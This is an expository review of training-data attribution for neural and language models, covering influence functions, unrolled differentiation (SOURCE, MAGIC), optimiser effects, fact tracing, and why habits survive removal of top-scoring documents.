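Unrolled differentiation accounts for the whole training run, but a direct implementation has to store every step of it. SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues propose, is a cheaper approximation. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each, estimating them from a handful of saved checkpoints. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps of size $\eta$ then multiplies the example's gradient by

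$$F(\sigma)=\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

Where the loss is steep, this factor is close to $1/\sigma$, as in the classical influence function. Where the loss is nearly flat, it approaches $\eta K$, because the number of steps limits how far the parameters can move. Over the whole range, it resembles the damped formula, $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$, with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $K=100$, $\lambda$ is 0.1. The two expressions then give 9.95 and 9.90 for a nearly flat direction with $\sigma=0.001$, but they differ more at $\sigma=0.1$, where they give 6.3 and 5. Damping can therefore represent how long the model trained, and need not be an arbitrary fix for numerical trouble.

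Each later segment of training multiplies an early example's effect by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$, so the effect fades along steep directions and persists along flat ones. An influence function computed at the end of training cannot represent this, which matters for models trained in stages.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image and text models of up to 120 million parameters, using six checkpoints and three segments. With scores from a single run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than feature similarity, TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every main task. When they averaged each method's scores over ten runs, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every main task except an image network trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. SOURCE also did well in two settings where influence functions work poorly: networks whose training stopped after three passes over partly mislabelled data, and networks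 trained first on one dataset and then on another. In the targeted test, removing SOURCE's top-scoring examples flipped more predictions than removing those of the other methods. SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC, while a variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much.

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly. It starts with the gradient of the behaviour measure at the final parameters and works backwards through the training run one step at a time. At each step, it reloads the saved state and the batch, calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the outcome, and passes the gradient back to the previous step. Adding up each training example's contributions across all steps gives its influence on that one behaviour measure.

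Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC's predictions with retraining after removing a random 1% of the data. On a CIFAR-10 image network, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also got the absolute losses nearly right.

MAGIC's predictions remain accurate to the end of the run, so the exponential divergence between runs that Schioppa and colleagues described is not inevitable. But Ilyas and Engstrom chose training procedures that are smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. They acknowledge that many standard procedures are not smooth and that finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the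 method cannot measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

The 0.97 also comes from removing a small, random subset of the data. The LDS fell as the share of data removed grew to 20%, because a linear approximation is less accurate further from the full dataset. The retraining used the same initial weights and order of examples, so the result applies to variations on one training run.

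MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it needs a separate calculation for every query. For a single query on CIFAR-10, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower, but their running time hardly grows with more queries. A developer studying one behaviour might need only one MAGIC calculation, because the measure of that behaviour can be an average over many prompts. That measure would have to be differentiable, such as the log-probability of a phrase, so a grade from another language model would not work.

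### The optimiser and the learning rate

Why do methods that follow the path still go wrong in ordinary training? Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divide the error into three parts:

- **Configuration error** arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developer used.
- **Algorithm error** comes from approximations, above all from replacing the true response with a straight line.
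- **System error** comes from rounding and from hardware that does not repeat a calculation exactly. Retraining has this error too, and it was small in their experiments.

Their reference value is only the change in one run's final loss when they leave an example out of the update at a single step and keep everything else the same. If the run passes over the data several times, the example is still used in the other passes.

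The largest configuration error concerned the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The existing formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which the change is the gradient times the step size, or learning rate. Developers train most modern models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient $g_t$ and of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

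$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\omega)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero, $\omega$ shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. At the first step $\hat m_t=g_t$ and $\hat v_t=g_t^2$, so each parameter moves by about $\eta_t$ whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose leaving out an example lowers one parameter's gradient from 4 to 2. SGD would move that parameter half as far, but AdamW's first step would hardly change. Leaving out the example also changes the two running averages, which affect many later steps. A formula for SGD doesn't account for AdamW's rescaling of the gradient or for these later effects.

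Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that tracks how the change affects both averages. They compared it with the SGD version on four models, all trained with AdamW: two small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and Llama 3.2-1B on instructions. The table gives the rank correlations between each version's scores and the measured effects.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
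|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
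| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the influence formula to the optimiser improved the correlation in every row and nearly doubled it for GPT-2. But the corrected formula still predicted poorly at higher learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.001, it was almost useless for the convolutional network. For Llama, its correlation reached 0.67 only at a twelfth of the highest learning rate tested.

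We would expect influence scores to be less accurate at higher learning rates, because larger steps take the parameters further from the point around which the formula makes its linear approximation. With the same number of steps, a lower learning rate produces a model that has learned less, so the scores become more accurate partly because there is less training to predict. A developer who picks the learning rate that gives the best model can't also adjust it to make the scores more accurate.

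Accuracy also depends on how many training steps remain. On the two MNIST networks, the corrected formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training but much less well near the beginning, because each further step adds to the error. This agrees with Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence scores predict only short stretches of fine-tuning. The pattern suggests that attributions to the last documents a model was trained on are more reliable than attributions to early ones, though Deng and colleagues tested no model larger than a billion parameters.

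They also found a formula that can flag unreliable scores without retraining. It estimates the size of the error in each example's score from the original run alone, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error on the MNIST networks.

The same trade-off appeared when the scores were used to select training data during a run. Looking more steps ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. On MNIST, the best horizon tested was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Scores with short horizons did as well as or better than scores that covered the full run, even though the developer ultimately cares about the full run.

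### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most discouraging results for language models. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model. In one experiment, the training data contained 20 answers to harmful requests and up to 230 harmless examples. They prompted the models for harmful content and checked whether each attribution method ranked a harmful training example first.

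When harmful examples made up half of the data, two influence-function approximations and plain gradient similarity usually ranked a harmful example first. When harmful examples made up 8%, these methods did so in only 0.1% to 7.3% of cases for Llama 2, which is no better than picking at random, and in 10% to 21% of cases for Mistral. Comparing the models' internal representations of texts succeeded in at least 96% of cases for both models.

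This mainly tests whether a method finds the expected data, and Li and colleagues did not remove single examples and retrain. Still, they had good reason to expect the harmful examples to matter. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone and about 90% after fine-tuning on the mixture. The harmful examples as a group clearly caused the change, so a method that ranks a linear-regression tutorial above all of them has failed to identify the cause. The success of representation similarity is weaker evidence about retraining, because a harmful query naturally resembles harmful training data whether or not any particular example had an effect.

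A second experiment did train new models, each on only the examples that one method selected. For classifying emotions and transforming sentences, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models. On simple arithmetic problems, all the selections worked about as well as the full dataset. These results show which examples are enough to teach a task, but the original model might have learned the task without them.

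One of the three reasons Li and colleagues give for the failures is that damping dominates the approximate Hessian, so its inverse becomes roughly a multiple of the identity matrix and the method reduces to gradient similarity. Consistent with this, methods with and without the Hessian often scored nearly the same in their results. A second reason is that there is no clear way to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the methods' accuracy was unstable across checkpoints.

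Their third reason is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not reflect changes in behaviour. The harmless and the harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance (0.13) but had completely different effects on its safety. This argument is less convincing because an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, so two changes of the same size can get very different scores. The experiment also doesn't cover EK-FAC or the methods that follow the training run, and MAGIC's result on Gemma-2B shows that accurate prediction is possible for at least some fine-tuned language models.

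Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, did retrain after removing data. Their method starts from a sentence the model has generated. They train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the sentence more likely and the other to make it less likely. The training examples whose loss differs most between the two copies get the highest scores. They assume that influence is roughly mutual, so if learning the sentence changes the model's loss on a document, learning the document probably helped produce the sentence.

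Researchers tested this on a small GPT-2-style model trained on two million tokens of literature. They took four generated sentences, removed the 20, 50 or 100 training examples with the highest influence scores (at most 0.6% of the data) and trained new models from scratch. The loss on the sentences rose more than when they removed examples chosen by word matching, text embeddings or an existing gradient method.

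This is the right kind of evidence, since the removals were targeted and the training was complete, but four sentences are very few. The training examples also overlapped. Each was 256 tokens long and began 128 tokens after the one before, so most of the text in a deleted example remained in its neighbours unless they were deleted too. That probably made the measured effects smaller. Because the score is an absolute difference, it doesn't show whether an example made the sentence more or less likely, which anyone planning a removal would want to know.

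For most of their comparisons, Berdoz and colleagues used a test that takes less compute than retraining. They took one gradient step on the top-scoring examples and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. The same method did best in both this test and the retraining experiments, which is some support for the test. But taking one more step on an example is a different intervention from never having trained on it.

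### One run or many

If runs on the same data differ, "the effect of removing this document" could refer to one particular run or to the whole distribution of runs. Let $f$ be the behaviour measure after retraining and $\hat f$ a method's prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

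Part of the gap between influence scores and actual retraining comes from error in the method, which a better method can reduce. The rest comes from variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data alone. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variation by fixing the initial weights and the order of the examples, so that the same data always gives the same model. They then ask how this specific model would have turned out with different data.

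A developer choosing the next training set mostly needs the average over training runs rather than the result of a single run. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds can estimate this, but it multiplies the compute required.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues target the whole distribution $\mu_{\mathcal D}$ of models that training on the dataset $\mathcal D$ produces. They define the influence of an example as some measure of how the behaviour of these models differs from that of models trained without the example. This could be the difference in their averages, the difference in their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move one distribution to turn it into the other. The LDS uses the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of it for the other measures.

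To predict the new distribution without retraining, researchers train several models on the full data, compute how each would respond to the removal, and shift its parameters accordingly. The shifted models approximate a sample of retrained ones. On a small task of predicting concrete strength, the predicted distribution was closer than the original one to the distribution of models retrained on a subset of the data. On handwritten digits, the method found examples whose removal would make the results vary less from run to run while barely changing their average, and retraining confirmed this. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report better results from distributional scores when deciding which training images to drop for a vision transformer.

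On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", as Mlodozeniec and colleagues put it. In their experiments, common attribution methods approximated the distribution after a single removal well, and they argue that earlier studies failed to see this because they used too few runs. That seems right for small removals, but it doesn't explain why MAGIC did so much better than TRAK and EK-FAC when all three were tested against the same retrained models.

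This framework yields influence functions under weaker assumptions than the classical derivation needs. Besides proving that unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the case where training draws its final parameters from a Boltzmann distribution, which gives models with a lower loss a higher probability. They prove that as this distribution concentrates on the lowest possible loss, moving each model by its influence function becomes the best small shift for turning the original distribution into the one that the changed training data would produce.

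The proof requires the removed example to have the same loss at every global minimum, so it doesn't cover cases where some equally good models have learned the example and others haven't. More generally, small shifts keep each model close to where it was. If removing some documents meant that 30% of runs settled on a different kind of solution, up from 10%, the shifted models would probably not show it.

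### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Instead of damping the Hessian to make it invertible, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, do without the inverse altogether. They sample many parameter settings near the trained ones, favouring those with a low training loss, and record how the loss on each training example and the behaviour measure vary across the sample. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and $\phi$ for the behaviour measure, the score is

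$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i,\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\phi(w)\big)$$

where $w$ is a parameter setting drawn from the sample. If the loss on a query tends to be low whenever the loss on example $i$ is low, then more weight on that example should lower the query loss. A covariance exists whether or not the Hessian has an inverse.

In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the sampled parameter has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1/4 (without the term that keeps the sample near the trained value). Its covariance with the loss on the 10 is −1.5, so the predicted shift from removing the 10 is −1.5, the same as with the classical influence function. For the loss on a query with the value 5, the Bayesian score predicts a rise of 1.53 and the classical score predicts 1.5, but the true rise is 4. The covariance accounts for some of the curvature that the classical formula ignores, but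 it still describes an infinitesimal change of weight, so it does little to correct the error from removing an example completely.

Kreer and colleagues report that the Bayesian method matches the best classical approximations at predicting the results of retraining. It works with any differentiable architecture, whereas EK-FAC covers only certain types of layer, which don't include normalisation layers. The Bayesian method needs no heavy computation beforehand, but it has to run the model on all the training and query examples for each sampled setting of the weights, so EK-FAC takes less compute when there are many queries. The Bayesian method has the advantage when there are few queries or when scores are needed between individual tokens.

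Sampling requires researchers to choose how closely the sample stays around the trained parameters and how strongly it favours a low loss. These choices partly define the score, much as the damping strength does for a classical influence function, and there is no established way to make them. Kreer and colleagues say in their conference slides that the method currently scales to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data.

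## Do the highest-scoring documents contain what taught the behaviour?

Even a perfect leave-one-out score shows only that one document mattered to one model. A developer assembling new training data won't reuse exactly the same documents, so they need to know which kinds of document to add or leave out. That requires a claim about a property of the documents, such as "documents that reassure the reader teach the model to validate feelings".

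People often infer which property of the training data taught a behaviour by reading the highest-scoring documents and looking for something they have in common. Suppose the ten highest-scoring documents for a model's habit of validating feelings all come from an advice column. They share a subject, a warm tone and a style of address, and the scores don't show which of these the model learned from. Testing whether one of these properties taught the habit means changing it across the training data, for instance by removing every document that has it, and training again.

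### Splitting a corpus by a property

Sindlinger and colleagues combined this kind of test with influence scores in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They proceeded in four steps:

1. Split the corpus into sentences that have a property and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another, with the same initial weights, only on the sentences without the property.
3. Keep the test queries that the full model passes and the filtered model fails. The full model apparently learned to answer these from the sentences with the property.
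4. Compute influence scores for those queries, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences have the property.

Four of the properties are grammatical phenomena. Each query is a pair of sentences, one of which breaks a rule, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. A training sentence's score is its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels much of what the two sentences share.

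The other tests concern facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To pass, a model must rank the right answer first in three different wordings. Sindlinger and colleagues used only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences, and their filter removed all of those sentences. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus, the filter also removed the sentences that mention only that entity.

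The models follow two GPT-2 designs. Those with 125 million parameters were trained on 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens, and those with 356 million parameters were trained on larger sets. The table gives results for the larger design, trained on either 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text or 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Top-10 precision is the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that have the property, and the table reports it for the best of three influence methods.

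| Property | Example of a correct and an incorrect sentence | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top-10 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
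| Binding reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts (openly licensed text) | | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts (Wikipedia) | | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Guessing would give 50% on the grammatical pairs and close to zero on the facts. K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without its final correction, worked best for grammar. TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves, worked best for facts.

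High precision did not coincide with a large effect from filtering. Existential "there" had the highest precision, at 86%, but that figure comes from only 69 queries that the filtered model failed, and filtering lowered the model's score by only 7 points. Filtering out reflexives lowered the score by 25 points, yet most of the top-scoring sentences for the reflexive queries contained no reflexive. The share of top-scoring documents that have some property is therefore weak evidence of whether the model depends on that property.

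Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 points, but this was the net result of larger gains and losses. On Wikipedia, the filtered model got 261 of the 659 facts that the full model had answered correctly wrong, and got 158 right that the full model had got wrong. Some gains may be real effects of the filter. For example, a model trained on very few mentions of "Warsaw" is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the full and filtered models were trained on their data in different orders, so chance probably explains some of the gains and losses. The smallest models, trained on 68 million tokens, show how large this problem can be. The full model passed 276 reflexive pairs that the filtered model failed, and failed 312 that the filtered model passed. Some of the queries kept in the third step may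 therefore not have depended on the removed data, which could make the influence methods look worse than they are.

The filters were also imperfect. In a manual check, the wh-island filter caught only 62% of the relevant sentences, so some high-scoring sentences that counted as misses may have had the property.

### Indirect evidence

Most of the other high-scoring sentences for the grammatical queries contained part of the phenomenon. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both contain a word that has to agree with "boy". For negative polarity items, some sentences had a negation but no such item, and others had the item but no negation. For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires,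 October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to the fact that they scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. A few sentences expressed the right relation with a different answer, or with no entity at all.

These partial matches look relevant, but Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove them and retrain. Filtered-corpus studies give some reason to think that such sentences do teach grammar. Researchers delete every sentence containing a construction, train a model on the rest and test it on that construction. Misra and Mahowald deleted phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that the model still learned the pattern from related ones. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of experiment on a wide range of constructions, where accuracy generally fell only a little for both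 transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network. But when Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into the training text, their models learned the grammar of these words from direct examples and not from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore suggest that some of the success in filtered-corpus studies may come from leftover word combinations rather than real generalisation.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find the indirect evidence and then retrained models without it. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked all the sentences by influence and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same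 length and similar word frequency. The retrained models started from the same initial weights as the originals and saw the remaining data in the same order.

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than the random removal did for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of 12. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking list of documents, though Dai and colleagues caution that they don't show the scores predict the size of the effect.

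Sentences that did contain the phenomenon made up at most 34% of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences overall, and usually less than 6%. For the five phenomena with enough of these sentences, removing a random 60,000 of them hurt accuracy less than removing the most influential indirect evidence. This doesn't show that direct examples matter less on average, because the direct examples were chosen at random and the indirect ones for their influence.

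One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It lacks the relative clause that the test pairs for this phenomenon put between the subject and the reflexive, but its reflexive still agrees with its subject. Across the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could measure this, the indirect evidence met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. This suggests that partial structure is the property a developer would look for in new data. Confirming this would require removing sentences based on their structure instead of their scores. The largest drops also tended to occur for phenomena that the models had barely learned, where the removal may just have shifted the models' preferences among the benchmark's sentence templates.

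### Finding the documents that state a fact

In fact tracing, researchers check whether an attribution method can find the training documents that state a fact the model has learned. The standard baseline is BM25, a search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, yet Sindlinger and colleagues cite studies in which it outperformed the attribution methods TracIn (Akyürek and colleagues) and TrackStar (Chang and colleagues). In their own tests, BM25 found sentences with reflexives with 100% precision, but this was almost guaranteed because their filter for reflexives also worked by matching words.

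Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to find out why gradient-based methods do badly at this. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, which it could only have learned from the fine-tuning documents. In one task, the documents describe made-up functions that always return the same value. In the other, they give rules for sending items at a depot to one of two queues. Each fact had between 1 and 50 documents. The function task also includes distractors, which are one-line documents that copy the query's wording but describe a different function. For a fact with $N$ documents, a method's recall is the share of those documents that the method ranks in its top $N$.

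With 50 functions and no distractors, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 as the number of documents per fact rose from one to fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and EK-FAC's to 0.18 or below. On the depot rules, no gradient-based method had recall above 0.32. BM25's recall stayed at 0.89 or above throughout, helped by the unique function names and the distinctive words in the rules.

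The fall in recall with more documents may not all be error, because accurate scores for redundant documents can be close to zero. Adding documents also reduced how often the model saw each one, because Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant. The model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were fifty.

### Why confident tokens lose their gradient

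Yu and colleagues traced much of the low recall to the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, $L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The negative log-odds, $L_{\text{LO}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is an alternative. Their gradients are

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla L_{\text{LO}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

and therefore

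$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{LO}}$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients for a token point in the same direction, but cross-entropy multiplies the gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. This factor is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A model that has learned a fact tends to give high probability to the tokens that state it, so these tokens contribute almost nothing to the document's score. Incidental words that the model still predicts poorly contribute much more. Computing the scores with the log-odds loss removes the factor and restores the gradient of the tokens that the model predicts confidently.

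Averaging over the whole document weakens the signal further, since the fact may take up only a few of its roughly 240 tokens. Yu and colleagues also tried averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For gradient similarity, on the functions with distractors and fifty documents per fact, recall was 0.01 with the standard score. It rose to 0.30 with the ten-token average alone, 0.35 with the log-odds loss alone, and 1.00 with both. On the depot rules, which remained harder, both changes together raised EK-FAC's average recall from 0.19 to 0.55.

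However, the new score no longer estimates the same quantity. The model was trained on cross-entropy, so giving a document slightly more weight moves the parameters along the cross-entropy gradient, and the log-odds score doesn't describe that movement. Better recall on the benchmark doesn't show that the new score predicts the effects of retraining any better.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

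Yu and colleagues did test this by retraining. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on an existing fact-tracing dataset with 1.56 million training examples, and chose 50 facts that it had learned. According to the dataset's annotations, 11,522 of the examples state one of these facts. The researchers removed either these examples or the same number chosen by an attribution method, and trained again.

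| Examples removed | Share of the annotated examples among them | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by TRAK, standard score | 13% | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, standard score | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 |

The log-odds loss clearly helped in this test, despite the theoretical objection. More surprisingly, removing every example annotated as stating the facts did much less damage than removing the examples EK-FAC chose, most of which had no such annotation. So recall in fact tracing can be a poor guide to which data the model needed. One likely reason is that the model learns how to answer a whole type of question from the highest-scoring examples. Removing the last set in the table also lowered accuracy by 14 points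 on other facts involving the same relations, but hardly changed accuracy on facts about different relations. A developer who used these scores to remove one fact would probably damage related facts too.

Another way to test a property is to add it to the training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) replaced documents in a batch of training data with ones that mention both entities of a fact, then retrained the model on the new batch. Accuracy on the chosen facts rose above its original level in every case, with little effect on other facts. In the reverse experiment, replacing documents that mention both entities only partly suppressed learning. Mentioning the two entities together therefore helps teach a fact, but removing all such documents may not prevent the model from learning it.

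Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, found a similar gap in a model that makes predictions from tables. They trained it on 5,000 synthetic tasks, each with a record of how a program had generated it. Some tasks contained a shortcut, a spurious correlation that a model might learn to rely on. When they estimated each task's influence on the model's behaviour on data with shortcuts, shortcut tasks were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole corpus, and 1.60 times as common in the top 5% for influence functions.

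They then removed each method's highest-scoring shortcut tasks, retrained, and compared the result with removing random shortcut tasks. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Removing the tasks chosen by influence functions lowered it by 0.030 more than removing random ones, and removing TracIn's choices lowered it by 0.023 more. Influence functions therefore did slightly better on this test, although TracIn was better at finding tasks with the right label. The difference of 0.007 is small, given that the effects of random removals in their main experiment had a standard deviation of 0.004, so the order of the two methods could easily change in a repeat. The gap between chosen and random tasks is larger, and the label can't explain it because all the removed tasks had a shortcut, so a developer would need more than the label to decide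 which shortcut tasks to remove first.

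## Why can a behaviour survive the removal of the data it is attributed to?

If either of two training documents is enough to teach a model some habit, the model loses the habit only when both are deleted. Accurate leave-one-out scores for the two documents are then both zero, so adding them wrongly predicts that deleting both would have no effect.

Adding up documents' scores to predict the effect of removing them together is a mistake, because a document's effect depends on which other documents are still in the dataset. A developer who scores documents one at a time and then deletes the top-scoring tenth of the dataset makes this mistake on a large scale.

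### Why single scores miss group effects

In simple regression one can calculate the effect of removing a group exactly. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, derive it for a line $y=\beta x$ fitted by least squares. If $r_s$ is the gap between example $s$ and the fitted line, removing a set $S$ changes the slope by

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{s\in S}x_s r_s}{\sum_{t\notin S}x_t^2}$$

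The numerator is a plain sum over the removed examples, and the denominator is the curvature from the remaining ones. The denominator shrinks with every removal, so each further removal tends to have a larger effect.

Suppose a line through the origin is fitted to four examples: two copies of $x=3,\,y=3$, which fit a slope of 1, and two copies of $x=1,\,y=0$, which fit a slope of 0. The fitted slope is 18/20, or 0.9. Removing one copy of (3, 3) lowers it by only 0.08, to 9/11, but removing both lowers it to zero. An influence function keeps the denominator at 20, so it predicts a drop of 0.045 for each copy and 0.09 for the pair, a tenth of the true drop. It also gives all four examples scores of the same size, though removing both copies of (1, 0) would change the slope by only 0.1.

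Konrad and Kuschnig call the influence of such examples joint, and masked when the examples look unimportant one at a time. Because of masking, removing the most influential example, recalculating, and removing the next can fail to find the set whose removal has the largest effect. In their illustration with five points, the three whose removal changes the slope most do not include the most influential single point, so a procedure that removes that point first can never find them. Trying every set is impractical even for small datasets, since checking all the ways to choose 10 examples out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond each. Konrad and Kuschnig found an algorithm that finds the best set without this search, but it relies on the effect being a ratio of two sums, as a regression slope is, and we have no such formula for a language model's habits.

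*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that one common shortcut for choosing a group of training examples to remove fails for certain data, because examples can amplify or cancel one another's effects. It also criticises measures such as the LDS that add up individual scores.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that when a behaviour depends on having enough documents of some kind, the influence of a group of them can be exponentially larger than the sum of its members' influences. Suppose a model acquires a habit if its training data contains at least 51 of a certain 101 documents, and each of them has a 70% chance of being in the data. One document makes a difference only if exactly 50 of the other 100 are present, which has a probability of about 0.0013%. Adding up this effect for 40 documents gives a prediction that removing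 them would make the habit 0.05 percentage points less likely. Removing them actually reduces its probability from near certainty to about 1%.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that these scores can still be useful for large, coherent groups, even when their predictions have high absolute and relative errors. It also found that a single Newton step, which uses the curvature of the remaining data, was surprisingly accurate in practice. In the four-example regression, a Newton step divides by 2, the curvature left after removing the pair, instead of by 20, and predicts the drop of 0.9 exactly. But a Newton step is still calculated around the trained parameters, and a neural network retrained from its starting point may reach different parameters from those the step predicts.

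### Seven habits that resisted filtering

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee published the most direct test of this problem for a language model's habits. They chose seven behaviours on which OLMo 3 7B differed before and after SFT. One was the tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid, which survived the removal of the top-scoring tenth of the documents. The others were using bold and similar formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal on political questions, giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user.

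To keep retraining affordable, they used a 1% sample of OLMo's SFT data, about 25,000 documents, and trained the model with LoRA. They scored every document for every behaviour with four families of methods:

- influence functions with EK-FAC
- a probe for the behaviour
- a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as grader
- activation-based scores, which compare how fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on a document with how it shifts them on queries that bring out the behaviour

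One study removed the top 10% or 25% of documents in each ranking and retrained the model, with random removal as the control. Removing the top 10% did no better than random removal at reducing any behaviour except refusal. Removing the top 25% still left most of the behaviour in place.

The retrained model scored lower on the probe for ethical frameworks, but it also scored like the model before SFT on all the other behaviours. The fine-tuning had evidently gone wrong in that run, so the drop is little evidence about the effect of removing the documents. For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also removed more and more of the data, following the grading model's ranking. The habit weakened as the dataset shrank, but just as much when they removed documents at random.

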